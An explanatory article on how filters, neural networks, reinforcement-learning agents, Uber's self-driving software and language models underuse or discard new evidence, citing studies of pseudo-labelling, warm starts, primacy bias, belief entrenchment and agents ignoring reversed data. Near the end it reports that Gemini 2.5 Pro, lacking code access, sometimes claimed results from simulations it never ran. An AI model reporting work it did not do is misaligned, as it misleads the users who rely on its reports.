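Sensors sometimes fail, so many tracking systems discard readings that look implausible. A common rule rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, using P + R as the variance. The limit is 3.0 units with the stated P of 0.01, but would be 4.2 units with the true P of 1. The filter therefore rejects a valid reading 4 units away, which should have moved the estimate by 2.

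Even with the correct variance, the filter would reject the earlier reading 10 units away, seven standard deviations out. Rejecting a single reading like this is sensible if sensor faults are more common than errors of that size. But if the target really has moved by 10 units, every new reading fails the same test. Without process noise, the limit never widens, so the filter never recovers.

A correct filter rejects a valid, normally distributed reading about 0.27% of the time, so it would reject five in a row about once in seven trillion sequences. Five consecutive rejections are therefore very strong evidence that something is wrong with the filter or the sensor. A program that tests each reading separately and keeps no record of rejections cannot use this evidence. Engineers can fix this by counting consecutive rejections and, after several, raising the variance or restarting the track.

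### Confident mistakes that carry a label

An over-confident network learns a lot from its mistakes in training with the standard log loss, also called cross-entropy, although people often assume the opposite. The slope of this loss has a size of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is largest when the network is confidently wrong. The same factor appears in gradient starvation, but there the small slopes come from examples that the network already gets right. The table compares log loss with the squared error (1 − p)², whose slope has a size of 2p(1 − p)².

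| Probability given to the correct label | Slope, log loss | Slope, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

With log loss, a mistake made at 98% confidence has 49 times the effect on training of a right answer at 98%. With squared error, the slope almost disappears for the most confident mistakes, so these mistakes barely change the model.

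Confidence still slows the correction somewhat under log loss, because the slope with respect to the logit cannot exceed 1 and a more confident mistake needs a larger change in the logit. If training changed only the logit, in small steps, it would take about twice as many steps to raise the correct label's probability from 0.01% to 50% as from 2% to 50%.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, measured the effect by training an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole set. In the second stage, the new pictures tended to produce much larger gradients than the ones the network had already seen. All of this depends on having a correct label and updating the weights. When a user presents new evidence to a language model in conversation, there is no correct label and the weights don't change.

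### Training on the model's own labels

Training gives new evidence too little weight when the model supplies its own labels. Developers often have many pictures but few labels, so they let the network label the rest and then train it on these pseudo-labels. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a 60% probability of "dog". If a person labels the picture "cat", the slope is 0.6 towards "cat". If the network's own answer becomes the label, the slope is 0.4 towards "dog", and training makes the network more confident in its mistake.

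Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this effect, which they call confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network for ten passes on the labelled part of CIFAR-10, then on all the pictures, using its probabilities from the previous pass as targets for the unlabelled ones. An extra term in the loss pushed each prediction towards a single class. When 500 of the 45,000 training pictures were labelled, the network's own labels outnumbered the human ones by 89 to 1.

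They tried two remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with the two labels blended in the same proportion, which tends to lower confidence. The other remedy puts at least 16 labelled pictures in every batch of 100, where there would otherwise be about one. The table shows error rates on held-out pictures:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
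|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels, no remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

A network trained on the 500 labelled pictures alone had an error rate of 43.6%. That figure comes from a different test set and a slightly different training procedure, but it suggests that self-labelling without a remedy may have increased the error rate. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the pictures it got wrong rose sharply during training, and that both remedies reduced it.

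The remedies worked less well for another network design, which still had an error rate of 29.5% with both in place and 500 labels. Arazo and colleagues found that it had fitted its own wrong labels and had not learned the labelled pictures properly, a clear case of a network giving good evidence too little weight against its own earlier predictions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and more varied distortions of the pictures together reduced the error to 10.9%.

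Early mistakes matter most because each round of training builds on the one before. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias became more severe with fewer labels, and that extra pseudo-labels from another source helped more when added early in training. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) describes other methods, which adjust the threshold for accepting a pseudo-label as training proceeds and re-initialise the network after each round so that its weights do not carry old errors forward.

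### Discarded examples and missing outcomes

Developers can also remove new evidence before training. Some methods for cleaning a dataset drop the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. Suppose a set of 10,000 pictures contains 200 dogs mislabelled "cat" and 100 correctly labelled hairless cats. If the classifier gives all 300 a 98% probability of "dog", each has a loss of 3.9, so the developer cannot use loss to tell the mislabelled dogs from the hairless cats. Dropping all 300 removes the labelling errors, but also every example that could have taught the classifier about hairless cats. The rule looks successful because most of the discarded examples are mislabelled. A person who checks a sample of them could find the cats.

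In other cases, the outcome never becomes known. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that each applicant will default on a loan, and the bank rejects anyone above 20%. For one group, the model predicts 30% but the true rate is 10%. The bank rejects all of them, so it never gets the repayment records that would show the error. If the model instead predicts 10% for a group whose true rate is 30%, the bank lends to them and soon sees the defaults. Retraining on the bank's own records therefore corrects estimates that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic.

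Making a few exceptions to the filter can supply the missing evidence. If the bank lends to 50 randomly chosen applicants from the rejected group and five default, that result is about 340 times more likely if the true default rate is 10% than if it is 30%. Even someone who gave the lower rate a prior probability of 1% should then raise it to about 77%. The experiment costs money if the model was right, and in medicine or driving a similar experiment may be too dangerous to run. An automatic system that passes difficult cases to people also lacks evidence about them if nobody records what those people decided.

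### Warm-started networks

A network can also make poorer use of new data simply because it has already trained on other data. Engineers who receive data in instalments would like to continue training yesterday's network, which they call a warm start, because it is faster than starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they converged, then on the whole dataset. They compared them with networks trained on the whole dataset from the beginning. The table gives accuracy on held-out pictures, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent:

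| Model and dataset | Trained from scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both halves came from the same distribution, so outdated data did not cause the loss of accuracy. In a related experiment, the images arrived 1,000 at a time, and the gap widened as more came in. A few passes through the first half were enough to lower accuracy. Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy, as expected, because its loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck.

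These networks did learn from the new pictures. In the main demonstration with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the warm-started network reached the same training accuracy as the one trained from scratch, and the new pictures produced larger gradients than the old ones. But what the network learned carried over less well to other pictures. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the solutions that would explain the full dataset most naturally.

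They found that warm-started networks could do as well as the others with some settings, such as higher learning rates, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The final weights of the successful networks also correlated little with the weights from the first round, so these networks had apparently forgotten most of what they had learned.

Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or batch normalisation, the shrinking alone multiplies the logits by λᴸ, so the predicted class stays the same but the confidence falls. With three layers and λ = 0.6, a logit gap of 10 shrinks to 2.2, and the confidence falls from 99.995% to 90%. The old pictures then produce larger gradients, closer in size to those from the new ones. In the experiment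 with 1,000 pictures at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch in much less time.

Two other tests count against over-confidence as the cause of the problem. Shrinking only the last layer also lowers confidence, but it did not close the gap, and neither did penalising confident predictions during training. Warm starts can also be useful. When the second dataset was small, networks first trained on a different dataset often did better than networks trained from scratch.

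### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own data by acting, so a poor start can also make the data it collects next worse. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Early experiences get used more because they have been in the buffer longer. If an agent draws one stored experience at random after each of a million steps, it will draw the first experience about 14 times on average, and one from the halfway point about 0.7 times.

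Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They tested an extreme case on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they trained it on those points 100,000 times, then returned to the normal one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

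A second experiment tested whether the later data were too poor to learn from. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough evidence to succeed but could not learn from it. This is stronger evidence of discounting than the warm-start results, because one network succeeded and another failed with the same data.

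Nikishin and colleagues then reset either the last layers or all the layers of an agent's networks at regular intervals, while keeping the buffer. They measured the average score over the middle half of the runs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Atari and robot scores use different scales.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
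| SAC, simulated control tasks | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, simulated control tasks from images | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

These are the best results across several settings for each method, and the intervals for SAC overlap. The benefit also depended on how heavily the agent reused its data. Resets more than doubled SAC's performance with 32 updates per step. They made little difference on one task that the ordinary agent already learned reliably. In a task with rare rewards, one agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but failed to learn from them. With resets, it learned to perform almost perfectly.

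Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly reduced performance. Dropout and penalties on large weights did not achieve what resets did. Performance drops sharply but briefly after each reset, which may be acceptable in a simulation but would be a serious drawback for a robot at work.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, report that standard deep networks gradually lose this ability when trained continually, until they learn no better than a shallow network. They found this on ImageNet and in reinforcement learning, across many variations in the network and the training algorithm.

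The ImageNet test, which also appears in an earlier paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell two classes apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The network had become worse at learning in general, rather than holding on to an old answer to the same question, since each task was new.

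Giving new data less weight over time is sometimes correct. The filter that assumed a stationary target gave its hundredth reading a weight of only 1%, which was correct if the target did not move. But a new task requires as much learning as the first one did, so a network that learns it less well has lost some of its useful ability to learn.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* suggests that loss of plasticity may explain the primacy bias. Nikishin and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning agent influences the data it receives, unlike a learner in the usual continual-learning test. Loss of plasticity and poor data collection could still occur together and make each other worse.

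*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes a remedy called continual backpropagation, which combines ordinary gradient descent with the continual re-initialisation of selected units. The method is similar to the resets of Nikishin and colleagues but changes only a small part of the network at a time, so it should avoid their sudden drops in performance. It prevented the loss of plasticity in the supervised tests and in a preliminary reinforcement-learning experiment.

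A later paper, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), looks for the cause of plasticity loss in the network's non-linear units. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, which have no such units, do not lose plasticity. Because deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, the paper explores non-linear networks that behave more like linear ones during training. It hypothesises that too much linearity limits what a network can represent, while too little makes it lose plasticity.

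### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's recorded data that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software repeatedly discarded the evidence of where she was going.

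The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for its category, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Without a record of movement, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
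|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

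Her positions alone showed that she was crossing. She was about ten feet from the central reservation when the system first detected her, had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before it. A filter that kept these positions each time the system reclassified her could have estimated her speed across the road.

The software also lacked a suitable prior for people crossing away from crosswalks. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The prior was not quite zero, since the software could still predict a crossing from observed movement if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks.

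The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a second design choice delayed its response. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Like the rejection of outliers, the delay protects against faulty readings but slows the response to real ones.

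Uber also limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to develop, longer than the time that remained. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not apply it to make the impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

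By a rough calculation from Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds. The lost history mattered because, on this estimate, the car could have stopped within those limits if the software had predicted the collision one second earlier.

The operator, whose job was to intervene in such cases, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road. It criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly, for removing the second operator from each car, and for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of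 the woman's movement with that system switched on. The system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

The crash shows how a system can lose evidence, but it does not show that over-confidence caused the loss. The NTSB's timeline lists the software's categories and predicted paths but no probabilities, so it does not show how confident the classifier was at each step. An unsure classifier that kept changing its answer would have erased the history just as often.

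Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. Uber's engineers knew the details of the crash when they made the changes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

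## How language models treat evidence that contradicts their answer

A language model usually has every earlier message of a conversation in its prompt, so new evidence is rarely lost before the model can use it, unlike a pedestrian's earlier positions, which Uber's software discarded. The evidence may still have too little or too much effect on the answer.

A language model's answer draws on information stored in its weights during training, such as which gene marks a certain type of cell, and on evidence in the prompt, such as a document, a data file, the output of a tool or someone else's opinion. When the stored information is false, the evidence can correct it only if it influences the answer more than the stored information does.

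A model should update its confidence by Bayes' rule, with its stored knowledge as the prior. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%. An adviser who is right only half the time should have no effect. A reminder of the model's first answer should also have no effect, because that answer came from knowledge the model still has.

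### Showing a model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, responds to advice about its answers. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city, one of them wrong by 50%. A second prompt then gave it another language model's answer and that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx", which would be impossible with human participants because they remember what they have just said.

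Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations of conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one about 12% of the time because of random sampling and small differences in wording.

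The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, after temperature scaling. Seeing the first answer raised confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it contained no new information. The table shows how far the final confidence in the first answer was above or below the correct Bayesian value, on average, in percentage points:

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
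|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the model could not see its own answer, disagreement made its confidence 30 points too low. Showing it the answer introduced an error in the opposite direction, and the two partly cancelled, leaving confidence about 9 points too high. A reader who saw only the 9-point figure would think the model was mildly over-confident and miss two much larger errors.

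When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. For the model that is 80% sure, an overreaction of that size would mean a fall of 43 points instead of 17, enough to reverse its answer. An average of ratios can be misleading, because cases in which the correct change is tiny can inflate it. But the confidence levels at which Gemma gave way show the same excess. A Bayesian should switch to the adviser's answer only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy:

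| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma therefore tended to abandon an answer it held with 75% confidence when the adviser was no better than a coin.

Kumaran and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why Gemma tends to keep an answer it can see. To test whether it simply copied the answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. This rules out pure copying, although an error about even numbers is much easier to spot than one about latitudes. To test whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge in the weights, they invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The effect remained,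 with Gemma changing its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The effect disappeared when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from a different model, with rates of 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Bayesian reasoning would produce the opposite pattern, because another model's answer would be new evidence, while Gemma's own answer was not.

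Kumaran and colleagues compare the effect of visibility to choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to value an option more once they have chosen it. They suggest the overreaction to disagreement may come from training on human preferences, which can make models too deferential. But deference alone would presumably make models give too much weight to agreement as well, and the researchers found little sign of that. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. The researchers could not compare o1-preview's confidence with Bayes' rule, because they had no access to its token probabilities.

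### Changes of belief that are predictable in advance

A model's own reasoning may also reinforce its first opinion, even without outside advice. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief entrenchment and proposes a way to measure it without knowing the right answers.

The method relies on the fact that, in Bayesian updating, the expected posterior equals the prior. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and is about to check a barometer. The barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so the chance of seeing it fall is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Her belief in rain would rise to 90% if it has fallen and drop to 37% if it hasn't. Weighted by the chance of each reading, the average is 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 37%, or 70% again. If she expected her belief to rise on average, she should already have raised it.

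He and colleagues turn this into a regression of the change in belief on the belief held before it:

b_posterior − b_prior = β₀ + β₁ b_prior + error

For a Bayesian, the expected change in belief is zero at every prior, so the slope β₁ should be zero. The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁, and a positive score means that higher prior beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

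They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions to accept or reject conference papers given the abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step, which researchers call chain of thought, or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read each step and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The table gives the slopes per step for chain of thought with no special instructions:

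| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these slopes differ significantly from zero except GPT-4o's in forecasting. They are small, but their effects can accumulate. If beliefs move away from 50% with a slope of 0.10 per step, a belief of 60% becomes 66% after five steps.

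He and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged critical thinking and one that told the model to hold on to its prior belief. Across all three prompts, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought slopes were positive. The three negative slopes all came from paper review with the instruction to hold on to the prior, even though that instruction should have produced the strongest entrenchment. Asking for critical thinking made little difference: the average slope was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no instructions. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 slopes for debate were negative and none differed significantly from zero, perhaps because the format requires one copy of the model to argue against the first opinion.

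A positive slope can reflect entrenchment, but it can also appear when a model corrects under-confident first beliefs. The average change over a set of real questions should be zero only if the first beliefs were calibrated. Suppose a model first gives a probability of 77% where its knowledge justifies 80%, and 23% where it justifies 20%. If further reasoning corrects both figures, the high one rises by three points and the low one falls by three, which gives a slope of 6/54, or 0.11. This is as large as most of the slopes in the table, even though the model's beliefs have improved.

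Errors in measuring the first belief have the opposite effect. If the judge scores that belief too high by chance, the next score will probably be lower, which looks like a change of mind. When such errors affect only the first score, the measured slope is

(β₁ × Var(b) − Var(e)) / (Var(b) + Var(e))

where Var(b) is the variance of the true first beliefs and Var(e) that of the errors. With a standard deviation of 25 points for the beliefs and 8 for the errors, a true slope of 0.10 would appear as almost exactly zero. Some error of this kind is likely, since the scores of other judges, including two people, had correlations of between 0.72 and 0.88 with GPT-4o's. It could have hidden some entrenchment, but it cannot explain why the slopes were positive.

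Accuracy helps to distinguish entrenchment from corrected caution, because correcting excessive caution should improve forecasts. Combinations of model, prompt and method with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores in forecasting. With chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. This supports entrenchment as the explanation in forecasting, although comparing combinations cannot prove that entrenchment caused the errors. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate such a link in paper review. They also did not test how models respond when new outside evidence arrives partway through.

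### Evidence in the records of research agents

Agents that do research have to respond to outside evidence from the experiments they run. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates.

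To study the reasoning, they took a sample of the agents' written records, called traces, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. The model then linked related steps, for example where evidence contradicted a hypothesis, and supported every label and link with a quotation that a program checked against the trace. The researchers searched the resulting networks for set patterns. They found these rates:

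| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| Agent states a hypothesis without a test for it | 53% |
| Agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The model's labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, they matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

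These rates are hard to interpret. The 68% is the share of traces with at least one neglected result, so longer traces are more likely to be counted. If an agent gathered 20 results and had a 5% chance of neglecting each one, 64% of its traces would contain at least one neglected result. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where many results may only confirm that a step worked, and it was 60% in hypothesis-driven tasks. The ideal rate of revision after refutation is also well below 100%, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. It is hard to say how far below without human traces coded in the same way.

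Ríos-García and colleagues also found more direct evidence that agents are weak at hypothesis-driven work. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run on the same task. One or two steps improved performance on procedural tasks, but agents identifying ions or working out molecular structures from spectra improved only when they received nearly the whole run. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance explained by the researchers' statistical model, while the choice of scaffold (the program that prompts the language model and runs its tools) accounted for only 1.5%.

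Agents have similar problems on longer projects. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to devise a method that would beat the remaining baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and succeeded in one of 15 runs. That run also beat the original paper's method.

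Garikaparthi and colleagues list over-confidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, which fits coding agents' tendency to overestimate their own success. They also list impatience, poor use of time, trouble with parallel experiments and limits on how much text the model can process, so the low success rate does not show how much harm over-confidence did.

### Withdrawing and reversing the data

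An agent's written trace may not show what determined its answer. The agent can describe a sound analysis and then give an answer it already knew. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the data and checking whether the answer changed too.

Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in single cells. One question asks which gene identified endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The correct option is PECAM1. They made three altered versions of the data file. In the first, they only shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers. In the second, they deleted PECAM1. In the third, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a wrong option, so that the data supported PAX7. For every question, they used a statistic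 chosen in advance to confirm that each version had the intended effect.

On the PECAM1 question, the answer was PECAM1 in all 16 runs with the original data. When the values were swapped, it was PECAM1 in 11 runs and PAX7 in five. When PECAM1 was deleted from the data, it was still the answer in all 16 runs. In one of these, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing from the file but called it "the only option left".

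Zhang and Li count an answer as evidence-grounded only if it passes three checks. The agent must answer correctly with the original data. When they withdraw the evidence, it must change its answer or report that the data cannot settle the question. When they reverse the evidence, it must choose the newly supported option. The table gives the results for the 18 questions, with three runs per model:

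| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. They followed reversed data in 61% of runs. Random variation does not explain the failures, since shuffling the file changed answers no more often than repeating the same run. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the models with confidence. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%.

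To find out whether stored knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten questions about genes. The table shows the averages for the Claude models on these ten:

| Measure | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

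The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough to find the reversed answer, but often did not act on it when they recognised the genes. However, across the 18 questions, the Claude models followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, compared with 57% of runs where they had not. If stored knowledge were the only obstacle, they should have followed the data less often where they had already answered correctly. Replacing the gene names with codes also removes other clues to meaning, so Zhang and Li treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation but not necessarily the only one.

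Withdrawing data is a weaker test than reversing them, because keeping the same answer can be reasonable. If an agent has to choose one of four genes and the data rule out three, the fourth is the best choice even when the file omits that gene. Withdrawing the data lowered the Claude agents' average confidence from 90 to 69 out of 100. However, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

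The answer format caused part of this problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn data and never with the original data. They chose it in only 6% of runs with reversed data, where it was the wrong answer.

The benchmark's scoring cannot detect any of this because it compares every answer with the original key. In nearly nine out of ten cases after a reversal, a run that followed the data scored lower than one that ignored them. Language models that graded the whole analysis made the same mistake until Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough.

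### When distrusting the data is right

In one of the reversed files, RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared to have an activity of about 55 in cone cells and 0.8 in rods. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" based on known biology. This diagnosis was essentially correct, since Zhang and Li had moved the values themselves, but they count the response as a failure to follow the evidence.

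A Bayesian could reach the same conclusion. Suppose one data file in a thousand has mislabelled values like these, and the chance that biologists are wrong about RHO is one in a million. Either error would make the surprising figures about equally likely, so the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the file is wrong. One strange measurement should not overturn a strong prior that is justified by a lot of earlier evidence.

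In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology, so this defence does not cover them. Agents should have found it easier to accept reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, but they followed these only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. Zhang and Li also object that agents doubted the data only when it contradicted the expected answer. Some selectivity is reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to be an error than an expected one. But an agent that suspects an error should say so and look for other signs of it, such as other marker genes in the wrong cells.

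The right answer also depends on what the user wants to know. A model should take its stored knowledge into account when asked what is true in general, but when asked what a particular file shows, it should answer from the file and warn the user if the file is probably wrong. A multiple-choice answer cannot include that warning.

### Correct updating in invented worlds

Language models can update probabilities almost perfectly under some conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces a test called ProteinWorld, in which everything is invented, even the protein names. Each world has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the model the prior probability of each class and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for every class,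 up to six times.

The researchers compared these probabilities with the correct posterior p, using a measure called KL divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(θ) ln(p(θ) / q(θ))

Here q is the model's distribution and θ runs over the classes. The measure is zero when q matches the correct probabilities exactly, and it heavily penalises a model that rules out a class too early. If the correct probabilities for two classes are 90% and 10%, an answer of 60% and 40% scores 0.23, while 99.9% and 0.1% scores 0.37.

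Even in simple worlds, models that had to state probabilities without reasoning first ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When three newer models could reason first, their divergence in the simple worlds fell almost to zero, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program's success in finding the true class. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips.

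In harder worlds, no exact formula gives the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Only this model was tested with code, so the result does not show how common this ability is.

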